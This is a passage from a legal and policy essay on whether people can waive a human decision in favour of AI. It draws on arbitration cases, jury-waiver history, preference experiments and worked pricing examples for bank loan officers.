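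The association could answer that its arbitrators delegate nothing, because the parties themselves ask the machine for a preliminary decision. That would not help an arbitrator who adopted the machine's analysis without forming her own. The effect on her award is also unclear, because the rule does not specify one, a gap ComplexDiscovery noticed in the bill.

Whether Californian parties may waive this rule depends on whom it protects. Since 1872, the state's Civil Code has provided that anyone may waive the advantage of a law intended solely for their benefit, but that private agreements cannot override a law made for a public reason. Feinberg drew the same distinction with his schoolchild. Parties who ask for a chatbot can waive the rule if the legislature wanted to protect them from an arbitrator who secretly leaves the work to one, but not if it wanted to maintain public trust in arbitration.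 The ban on delegation appears in the same act as rules about invented citations and confidential data, which suggests that secret and careless use was a large part of the legislature's concern.

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms but does not define "arbitrator." Amy Schmitz, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, questions whether courts would enforce an award that no human had signed. David Horton, another law professor, warns that federal law may override a state's categorical ban on AI in arbitration. He also expects that states could try to allow fully automated arbitration under conditions about fairness and transparency.

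### Two challenges to awards made with AI

In the first American challenge over an arbitrator's use of AI, a man named LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award he had lost to the games company Valve. He argued that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, published by SVAMC, a Silicon Valley arbitration centre, sets out his evidence. The arbitrator had produced 29 pages in 15 days over the Christmas holidays, had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing, and had included facts that nobody had put before him. LaPaglia also relied on ChatGPT's opinion that a machine had probably written the award, which is one reason The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) called the claim "iffy". In December 2025 the court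 dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on his claim.

A court in Quebec did decide the question, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, on 22 April 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this was apparently the first time a state court had set aside an award drafted with AI. An association of private care homes had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for one of its members. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. None of the authorities he cited of his own accord existed, including three court decisions and an article supposedly by a well-known professor. He later explained that he had written the award himself, asked a legal AI tool to add some authorities, and not checked them.

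The judge concluded that the arbitrator had probably handed over part of the decision, but that inference is open to doubt. If the arbitrator's account is true, he had already reached his conclusion and the machine supplied bad arguments for it, which was careless but not the same as letting the machine decide. The judge reasonably answered, though, that a proper check might have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

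The reasons for the ruling matter more for waiver. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* explains that the judge asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties had chosen. They had picked a particular person, so he had to do the job himself. On this reasoning, the arbitrator owes this duty to the parties, who can release him from it. Arbitration Matters draws that conclusion and suggests that parties could entrust some or all of the decision to an AI system, but would then have very little room to challenge the result.

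The ruling does not quite establish this. The judge also mentioned public confidence in justice and the absence of human values in AI output, and two companies cannot remove those concerns by contract. But he treated them as risks to weigh rather than grounds for a ban. He accepted that arbitrators may use AI to assist them, and he would uphold a reasoned award if AI had played only a minor part in it.

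### From no jury to no human

The New York judges of 1858 feared that if a defendant could give up one juror, he could give up all of them. Defendants did later gain the power to give up the whole jury, and few people now find that alarming. An enthusiast for machine judges might extend the reasoning and argue that a defendant who can choose a single judge over a jury can also choose to have no human judge.

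The older cases do not support this last step by themselves, because in every one of them another human still decided. Patton had eleven jurors, while Scoppola and the defendants who gave up the whole jury had a judge. The Finnish applicants had a human arbitrator, though they had reason to distrust him. The courts were only comparing some human deciders with others, so they did not have to consider whether a human was necessary. Their rulings therefore don't settle whether a person can waive human decision-makers altogether.

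The human who remained after a waiver often had to protect the defendant from a bad waiver as well as decide the case. *Patton* requires the judge to consider whether to accept the waiver. In *Natsvlishvili and Togonidze v. Georgia* (2014), the Strasbourg court approved a plea bargain on condition that the defendant had accepted it voluntarily and in full awareness of the facts and consequences, and that a judge could review its content and how the parties had reached it. A court could separate the two jobs by having a judge question the defendant about his choice before a machine tried the case. This would meet the conditions in the older rulings, at least where no law bans automated judgments. It would be absurd for a small loan, because an officer who interviewed every applicant about her choice could decide the loan in the same time. The Strasbourg test requires only safeguards in proportion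 to what the person gives up, so a clear notice and a later review would probably be enough.

People have occasionally tried to avoid human judgment. In *Ashford v. Thornton* (1818), an Englishman accused of murder claimed an ancient right to trial by battle instead of by jury. The judges found that the right still existed, his accuser declined to fight, and he went free. Parliament abolished trial by battle the next year. In 1982 a New York judge, Alan Friess, let a pickpocket call a coin toss to decide whether he would serve twenty or thirty days. The state's judicial conduct commission ruled that Friess should be removed, partly because of the toss. The pickpocket had no complaint, so evidently a defendant could not release the judge from his duty to decide. But the outcome of a fight or a coin toss doesn't depend on the evidence, while the decision of a machine that reads the file does.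 These episodes are therefore a stronger argument against arbitrary decisions than against decisions made without a human.

Private disputes are different because the parties could end them without anyone deciding them. Two builders who disagree about an invoice may split the difference, or even toss a coin, and a court will normally hold them to what they agreed. It is hard to see why they may not also agree to accept a machine's reading of their contract. A state can reply that an award is more than an agreement, because its courts enforce awards with almost no review of the merits, and that it may therefore reserve this privilege for awards by human arbitrators. France could take that position and still let the builders sue each other for breaking a promise to accept the machine's answer.

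This suggests a better limit than the number of humans left. People can more easily hand a decision to a machine if they could have settled the matter between themselves. A prosecutor and a defendant cannot settle guilt without a judge, and separated parents cannot settle their child's interests with finality, but a bank and a borrower need nobody's permission to agree on a loan or to walk away. The applicant is therefore closer to the builders than to Scoppola in what she gives up. Her bargaining power may be closer to Pechstein's, particularly if every lender available to her offers the same machine on the same terms.

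## Choosing the machine for speed or price

Most people who give up a human decision will have an ordinary reason, such as getting the money by Friday or saving a fee. Without appealing to dignity, critics can still object that customers often don't know what they are giving up or have nowhere else to go, and that each customer who chooses the machine makes things harder for those who want a human. How serious these objections are depends partly on what people do when offered the choice, which researchers have begun to test.

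### Experiments with waiting time and errors

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) measured how much accuracy people would give up for a faster decision about welfare benefits. Their first study asked a representative sample of 987 Americans to compare a public servant who needed eight weeks to decide with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful rejections. Participants rated different combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). On average, the 506 people who answered for themselves would give up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved. In a British study of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, 739 people would give up 5 points per week. When the program was as fast and accurate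 as the official, British participants still slightly preferred the official, with an average rating of 45.4.

On average, then, people will trade a human decision for speed, and they don't need a very large gain in speed to do so. But people claiming benefits were less willing to let the program decide, by nearly 6 points on the scale in both countries. In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, by 6.4 points in America and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British participants could earn money by guessing correctly. A legislator who has never claimed benefits may make the same mistake. This is a reason to let each claimant choose for herself, provided the welfare office cannot pressure her.

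Job seekers also value having a human decide. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,919 Americans saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied at random on six features. A system in which a human made the final decision was about 27 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one in which AI decided alone. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent had almost the same effect. The option of a human evaluation from the start added 13 points, and human re-review after a rejection added 16.

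Re-review did not matter more to people when the system made more mistakes, as it should have if they wanted it only as protection against mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value such procedures partly for their own sake. But the descriptions did not mention how well the re-review worked, so respondents may have expected an employer with a bad system to have bad reviewers too. The results are averages, so a minority with strong feelings could account for much of the 27 points. These job seekers also did not have to weigh a human decision against fees or waiting times, which were not among the six features.

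People applying for real jobs behaved differently. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment company that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned about 70,000 applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice of the two. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that the researchers mentioned convenience as a possible reason and that applicants could book AI interviews sooner.

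These applicants gave up less than the figure suggests, because they waived only a conversation with a human. A human recruiter still reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire, and the company told applicants so. Choosing the AI was also reasonable. When the researchers assigned the interviewer, 9.7 per cent of applicants received an offer after an AI interview and 8.7 per cent after a human one, and reports of gender discrimination were almost half as common with the AI. Still, about 5 per cent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine.

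### Choosing the decider who will favour you

A person may also pick whichever decider she expects to treat her better. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) had 744 online participants solve puzzles as "workers". Each worker then chose whether an algorithm or another participant, acting as a manager, would decide if she or a rival won 50 pence. In the basic version, 47 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 59 per cent in a version where workers knew that it ignored gender.

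Most workers preferred a manager, although the algorithm picked the better worker 67 per cent of the time and the managers only 56 per cent. That preference was sensible for a worker who thought she had done badly, because each mistake moved 50 pence from the better worker to the weaker one. Workers who were more confident in their own performance did choose the algorithm more often.

Fumagalli, Rezaei and Salomons (2022), in *OK computer*, found a similar pattern using workers' actual performance. They measured how much workers on an online platform would pay for their preferred recruiter. Those who had done well relative to others preferred the algorithm, and those who had done badly preferred the human. According to the study's registry entry, *OK Computer*, the researchers based the human option on 22 Dutch university students, working out how much weight each had given to applicants'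 speed and demographic characteristics. They then applied one randomly chosen student's weights to each worker who chose the human. So the experiment measured what workers expected from human judgment, without giving them any individual attention.

*The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025), which summarizes the same experiment, adds that workers had no clear preference overall, but that those who wanted a human and got the algorithm lost more than those who wanted the algorithm and got a human. If the same is true of loans, a bank that cannot tell which a customer wants should give her the officer, but this is not a reason to do so after she has asked for the machine.

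### What customers know when they choose

These participants knew they were choosing between a human and a machine, but a bank's customer may not. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers, tested what happens when people learn that AI will match them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those who learned this than among either those who expected a human to do the matching or those who had no information about who or what would do it. People who are told nothing evidently behave much as if a human were in charge, so a bank that doesn't tell customers about its system will end up using it on some who would have objected.

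Mentioning the system in the terms and conditions is hardly better. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, an essay for the research institute Data & Society, Kane (2026) writes that it is well documented that most internet users do not read such terms before using a new app. She adds that those who do often face a false choice. They can switch off location tracking in one app while another still needs it, or give up their smartphones and lose touch with their communities.

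Her two complaints have different remedies. A bank can deal with unread terms by putting two buttons on the screen, one for the system and one for the officer, with the price and waiting time beside each. The buttons don't help if every lender in the country has dismissed its loan officers, because then even a fully informed applicant has no free choice.

Even a customer who knows that a machine will decide may misjudge her chances. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, asked people to write a job application and then decide whether to submit it under four arrangements, ranging from evaluation by humans alone to evaluation by ChatGPT alone. With ChatGPT alone, application rates were 4.6 percentage points lower for women and 3.2 points lower for men than with humans alone. The researchers also had the unsubmitted applications evaluated. Women who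 disliked competition got the best ChatGPT evaluations of any group but were the least likely to apply.

Here ignorance led people to avoid a machine that would have favoured them, whereas critics of waiver usually worry that it leads people to accept one that will harm them. Someone who makes this mistake keeps her right to a human decision and is worse off for it. A law against waiver would impose the same result on women who had judged their chances correctly.

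Explaining the technology may not change many minds. Dargnies and colleagues showed one group of workers the exact formula the algorithm used, and this didn't make them any keener on it. A loan applicant would probably find a few facts about results more useful, such as how many applicants with similar incomes the system and the officers each refuse, and how often a reviewer reverses a refusal. The comparison would have to allow for differences between customers who choose the system and those who choose an officer.

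People also find it hard to weigh a small reward now against a harm that may last for years. Huq cites research on privacy in which people accepted low rewards in exchange for a possible "permanent negative annuity in the future". This strengthens the case against long-term waivers, but it hardly applies to a waiver for one application, whose result the applicant will know within minutes.

### When a discount becomes a penalty

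Suppose a bank has always charged €100 to process a loan application, with an officer deciding. If it adds an automated option for €70, it is making an offer, because customers who want the officer are no worse off than before. If it instead charges €100 for the automated option and raises the officer's price to €130, the difference is still €30, but the bank is penalising customers for refusing the machine, because the officer now costs them more than before.

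Comparing a bank's prices with last year's doesn't always show whether it is pressuring customers to accept the machine. A new bank has no earlier prices, and an old one can raise all its prices in January and announce a discount in February. Costs are a better guide, probably under European data protection law too. If an officer's decision costs the bank €30 more than the machine's but the bank charges €100 more for it, the other €70 looks like pressure.

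How the bank presents the price difference matters too. Huq cites research on privacy by the economist Alessandro Acquisti and his colleagues Leslie John and George Loewenstein. They found that the value people placed on privacy depended on whether they were asked how much money they would accept to disclose private information or how much they would pay to protect information that was otherwise public. People generally want more for something they already have than they would pay to get it. A bank could therefore get more people to choose an officer by presenting the officer as standard, with €30 off for the machine, than by presenting the machine as standard and the officer as a €30 extra.

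Neither result would show what customers "really" want. But if the law entitles the applicant to a human decision from the start, the bank is paying her to release it from a duty, and it should present the deal as a discount for giving up a right. Where she has no such right, as with most loans in Britain, a decision by the loan officer is an extra service, and the bank may fairly advertise it as one.

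A bank can also penalise customers by making them wait. An officer may need three days to read the file and ring an employer, or the wait may be that long because the bank employs one officer for the whole country. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. So a bank could drive most customers away from its officers without charging them, by letting the queue grow.

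The discount will tempt poor customers most, since €30 means more to them. Forbidding it would be a poor way to help them, because they would have to pay for an officer they would rather do without. A stronger concern is that if the rich keep their officers and everyone else takes the machine, the customers with the most influence over the bank will never experience the machine's mistakes. Regulators should therefore check the quality of the cheaper option closely, particularly for the customers who are most likely to choose it.

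### Consent given by software

Some people would like software to make such choices for them. Suppose the applicant tells a digital assistant to find her the cheapest loan by Friday, and it applies to six banks and ticks the box for an automated decision at each. It is doubtful whether she has waived her right to a human decision.

Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023), in *Automating privacy decisions*, examined this problem for privacy choices in general. They conclude that fully automated decisions almost always conflict with European law, which requires consent to be a clear affirmative act by the user. Partly automated decisions can be lawful, for instance if the assistant recommends an answer and the user confirms it. Refusing by software is easier. The GDPR expressly lets people object to some uses of their data "by automated means". Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites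 not to share the user's data, is enforceable in California, but it would not count as valid consent in Europe.

So an assistant could probably tell every bank that its user insists on a human, but could not accept a machine for her without asking. This difference makes sense because she can usually correct a mistaken request for an officer by choosing the machine herself, whereas if the assistant wrongly accepts the machine, the system may refuse her before she knows about it. But a mistaken request for an officer can also hurt an applicant who needs the money by Friday, since she may find out too late that her assistant has put her in a three-day queue.

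The rule seems too strict for a person who gives clear instructions. If she tells the assistant to accept automated decisions on this loan from any lender, it is carrying out her choice, much as a solicitor might. If she only tells it to find the cheapest loan, it has less authority to accept an automated decision, because she may never have thought about who or what would decide. It has even less if it has merely learned from her past behaviour that she likes quick answers. Morel and Fischer-Hübner mention proposals to automate consent based on a user's observed preferences. But correctly predicting that she would consent doesn't replace asking her, just as a surgeon still has to ask a patient who would agree to an operation.

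The default settings a developer chooses for an assistant also pose a danger that no individual user can see. If a popular assistant ranks loans by price alone, it will send almost all its users to the machine, including many who would have paid a little more for an officer. The developer would then have more influence than any of the banks over how many people give up a human decision. It could also make officers much more expensive for everybody else.

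### How one customer's choice raises another's price

Suppose a bank's human desk costs €500,000 a year for premises, training and supervision, plus €20 per case for the officer's time. With n users a year, the cost per case in euros is 500,000/n + 20.

| Users of the human desk | Share of fixed cost per case | Officer's time | Cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | €10 | €20 | €30 |
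| 10,000 | €50 | €20 | €70 |
| 2,000 | €250 | €20 | €270 |

If 48,000 of the 50,000 customers move to the machine, the desk becomes nine times as expensive for those who stay, at €270 each. No single customer causes this increase. When one person leaves a desk with 2,000 users, the desk saves €20, but the others have to cover her €250 share of the fixed cost, which adds about 13 cents to what each of them pays. The price will probably rise above €270, because some of the 2,000 will give up at that price and leave fewer people to share the fixed cost.

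The example also shows a weakness in using costs to tell a discount from a penalty. At 2,000 users, the bank could charge €270 for an officer without making a profit. That price would still push people to the machine as effectively as a penalty would.

This doesn't mean that the customers who left have wronged anyone. People who shop online make it harder for a village shop to survive, but the other villagers have no right to demand that they keep buying bread there. Similarly, a customer who wants a human officer has no claim on the other customers. If the law promises her a human decision, her claim is against the bank, or the state that made the promise, and they have to keep human decisions affordable.

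They could do this by spreading the fixed cost. If the bank charged all 50,000 customers €10 towards the desk, whether they chose the officer or the machine, a customer who wanted an officer would pay €30 in total, however many others wanted one. The other 48,000 would pay €10 plus the cost of running the machine. They would get something for their €10, because they may want an officer next time or need one to correct a mistake, though they may still complain about paying for something they do not use. European law already requires a similar arrangement for later reviews, which a bank cannot normally charge people for requesting. A bank that has to employ reviewers anyway can also let them make some first decisions, which would bring the cost below €270.

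Forbidding waivers would also bring the price back to €30, but it would be wasteful. The desk would have to handle 48,000 cases for people who did not want an officer, at €20 each, or €960,000 a year before subtracting what the machine would have cost. The 2,000 people who wanted an officer would save €240 each, or €480,000 in total. The €10 charge saves them the same amount without the extra work.

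These sums leave out anything officers learn from seeing ordinary cases. An officer who sees only 2,000 unusual customers a year may lose his sense of what a normal file looks like and become a worse reviewer. If so, the bank has a reason to send him some ordinary files, though far fewer than 48,000.

### When asking for a human counts against you

Even a free human desk could become useless if asking for an officer made a customer look like a bad risk. This is the unravelling effect already mentioned in connection with lie detectors. The law professor Scott Peppet applied this economic idea to personal data in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). An insurer might offer cheaper cover to drivers who accept a tracking device. Careful drivers accept, the insurer begins to suspect those who have not, and eventually almost everyone feels obliged to accept.

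In another invented example, five applicants know how creditworthy they are. On a scale of 100, they would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. The machine measures creditworthiness accurately. The officer cannot tell them apart, so he treats everyone who comes to him as average for the group.

| Round | Applicants who want the officer | How he rates each of them | Who leaves for the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
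| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 2 | 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

In the end only the worst applicant asks for the officer, and the officer knows it. The applicant who would score 50 might have preferred an officer for reasons unrelated to her credit, but she would have lost 20 points by staying with him. The other customers' choices have removed most of the value of her right, although the bank has not broken any promise to her.

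The process depends on the strong assumptions that applicants know roughly how the machine will rate them and care about little else. In the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, the women who would have done best with ChatGPT did not know it. Some people choose an officer because they dislike machines, have an unusual history or want to ask a question. The more of these people there are, the less an officer can infer from someone's choice to see him. Making the human desk cheap therefore also helps with this problem, because it attracts more applicants with ordinary reasons.

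The evidence about who chooses the machine is mixed. The strong performers studied by Fumagalli and colleagues preferred the algorithm, as the theory predicts. But in Jabarian and Henkel's Philippine experiment, applicants who chose the AI interviewer had lower scores on language and analytical tests than those who chose a human. One likely reason is that the Philippine applicants chose only who interviewed them, not who judged them. They all took the same tests and a human recruiter made every decision, so a weak applicant could not avoid scrutiny by choosing a human interviewer.

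If that pattern held for a bank, asking for an officer would be a good sign and taking the instant decision would be a bad one. This might happen if people who urgently needed cash were the keenest on speed. The choice would still do harm, but to customers who waived the right rather than those who kept it.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi developed with data from the Philippine experiment. If employers ignore which interviewer an applicant chose, workers gain and employers lose, because employers hire more people, including more bad matches. If employers secretly use the choice as information, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. If everyone knows the choice counts, employers and strong applicants gain slightly, while weak applicants do worse than if the employer assigned interviewers at random.

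The law could forbid banks to draw conclusions from the choice, just as German courts may not hold an accused person's refusal of a lie detector test against him. But in the model, ignoring this information costs the bank money, so it would be tempted to break the rule. Regulators could enforce the rule fairly well against a scoring system by inspecting its inputs. Bank officers are harder to control because they know when a customer has asked to see them.

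The bank could also send the officer some applications at random, without telling him which ones. If half his files came from people who had not asked for him, he could conclude much less from finding hers among them. The bank would need to handle the random files quickly and without an extra fee, so that nobody was worse off for being selected. These files could also let the bank meet its legal duty to keep a reviewer competent, and they would allow a fair comparison between the officer and the machine because they would come from ordinary customers.

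A right to a later review largely avoids the problem, which is an advantage over a right to choose the first decider. When a customer asks for a review, the bank has already seen her score and refused her, so it learns little from her request. It may even infer that she has evidence of a mistake.

### Whether an individual right can protect other people

Huq doubts that a right belonging to individuals is a good way to deal with harms to society as a whole. One such harm is the state using a dangerous power too often, which requiring a human can discourage by making each decision more expensive. His example is the lethal drone, which an army might use much more if no human had to take part. He also considers that people may trust machines too much, and that automation may give governments and large companies even more power over everyone else.

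He accepts that these worries are reasonable but thinks other measures would address them better. Frequent audits are a more reliable check on a system than complaints from whichever individuals happen to make them. He also thinks it takes "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals, whom a state or company can pressure in many ways, to use their rights together effectively enough to change the balance of power. He points to fifty years of experience with procedural rights in American criminal justice, where the state has often found other ways to get what it wanted. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly, or share the gains from automation more widely.

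A supporter of a ban on waiver could use part of this argument to defend the ban. If rights fail to protect society because individuals use them unevenly, the law should stop relying on individuals and require a human in every case. A bank could not then buy off its customers one at a time. This is a fair reply to Huq's point about scattered individuals, and it has some force when the state imposes penalties. Suppose an agency needed a human to approve every accusation of benefit fraud, but could offer people a smaller fine if they waived this. The agency could then accuse many more people, some of them innocent. Each person who took the smaller fine would have chosen sensibly, but together they would have removed the main limit on how many people the agency could accuse.

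In lending there is no such power to restrain, and rules aimed at the harm itself would work better than a ban. An audit can show whether a system misjudges people with unusual histories, including those who never complain. A shared charge can keep human decisions affordable. Huq also suggests that human decisions may help the law develop, because a human can apply a vague standard to a new situation, which leaves room for the standard to change. But that requires humans to decide only some cases, especially new and difficult ones, and not routine ones such as a €3,000 used-car loan for a woman with a steady salary.

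The case for a ban is stronger if the milder measures fail. If regulators found that banks kept punishing customers who ask for an officer, in ways too subtle to prove, they would have a good reason to remove the choice so that banks could not draw conclusions from it. But they could do this without requiring a human first decision. Britain has removed the choice by having a machine make the first decision on most loans and guaranteeing everyone a review. If the only aim is to stop banks from drawing conclusions from who asks for a human first decision, either rule would work, and the British one is cheaper.
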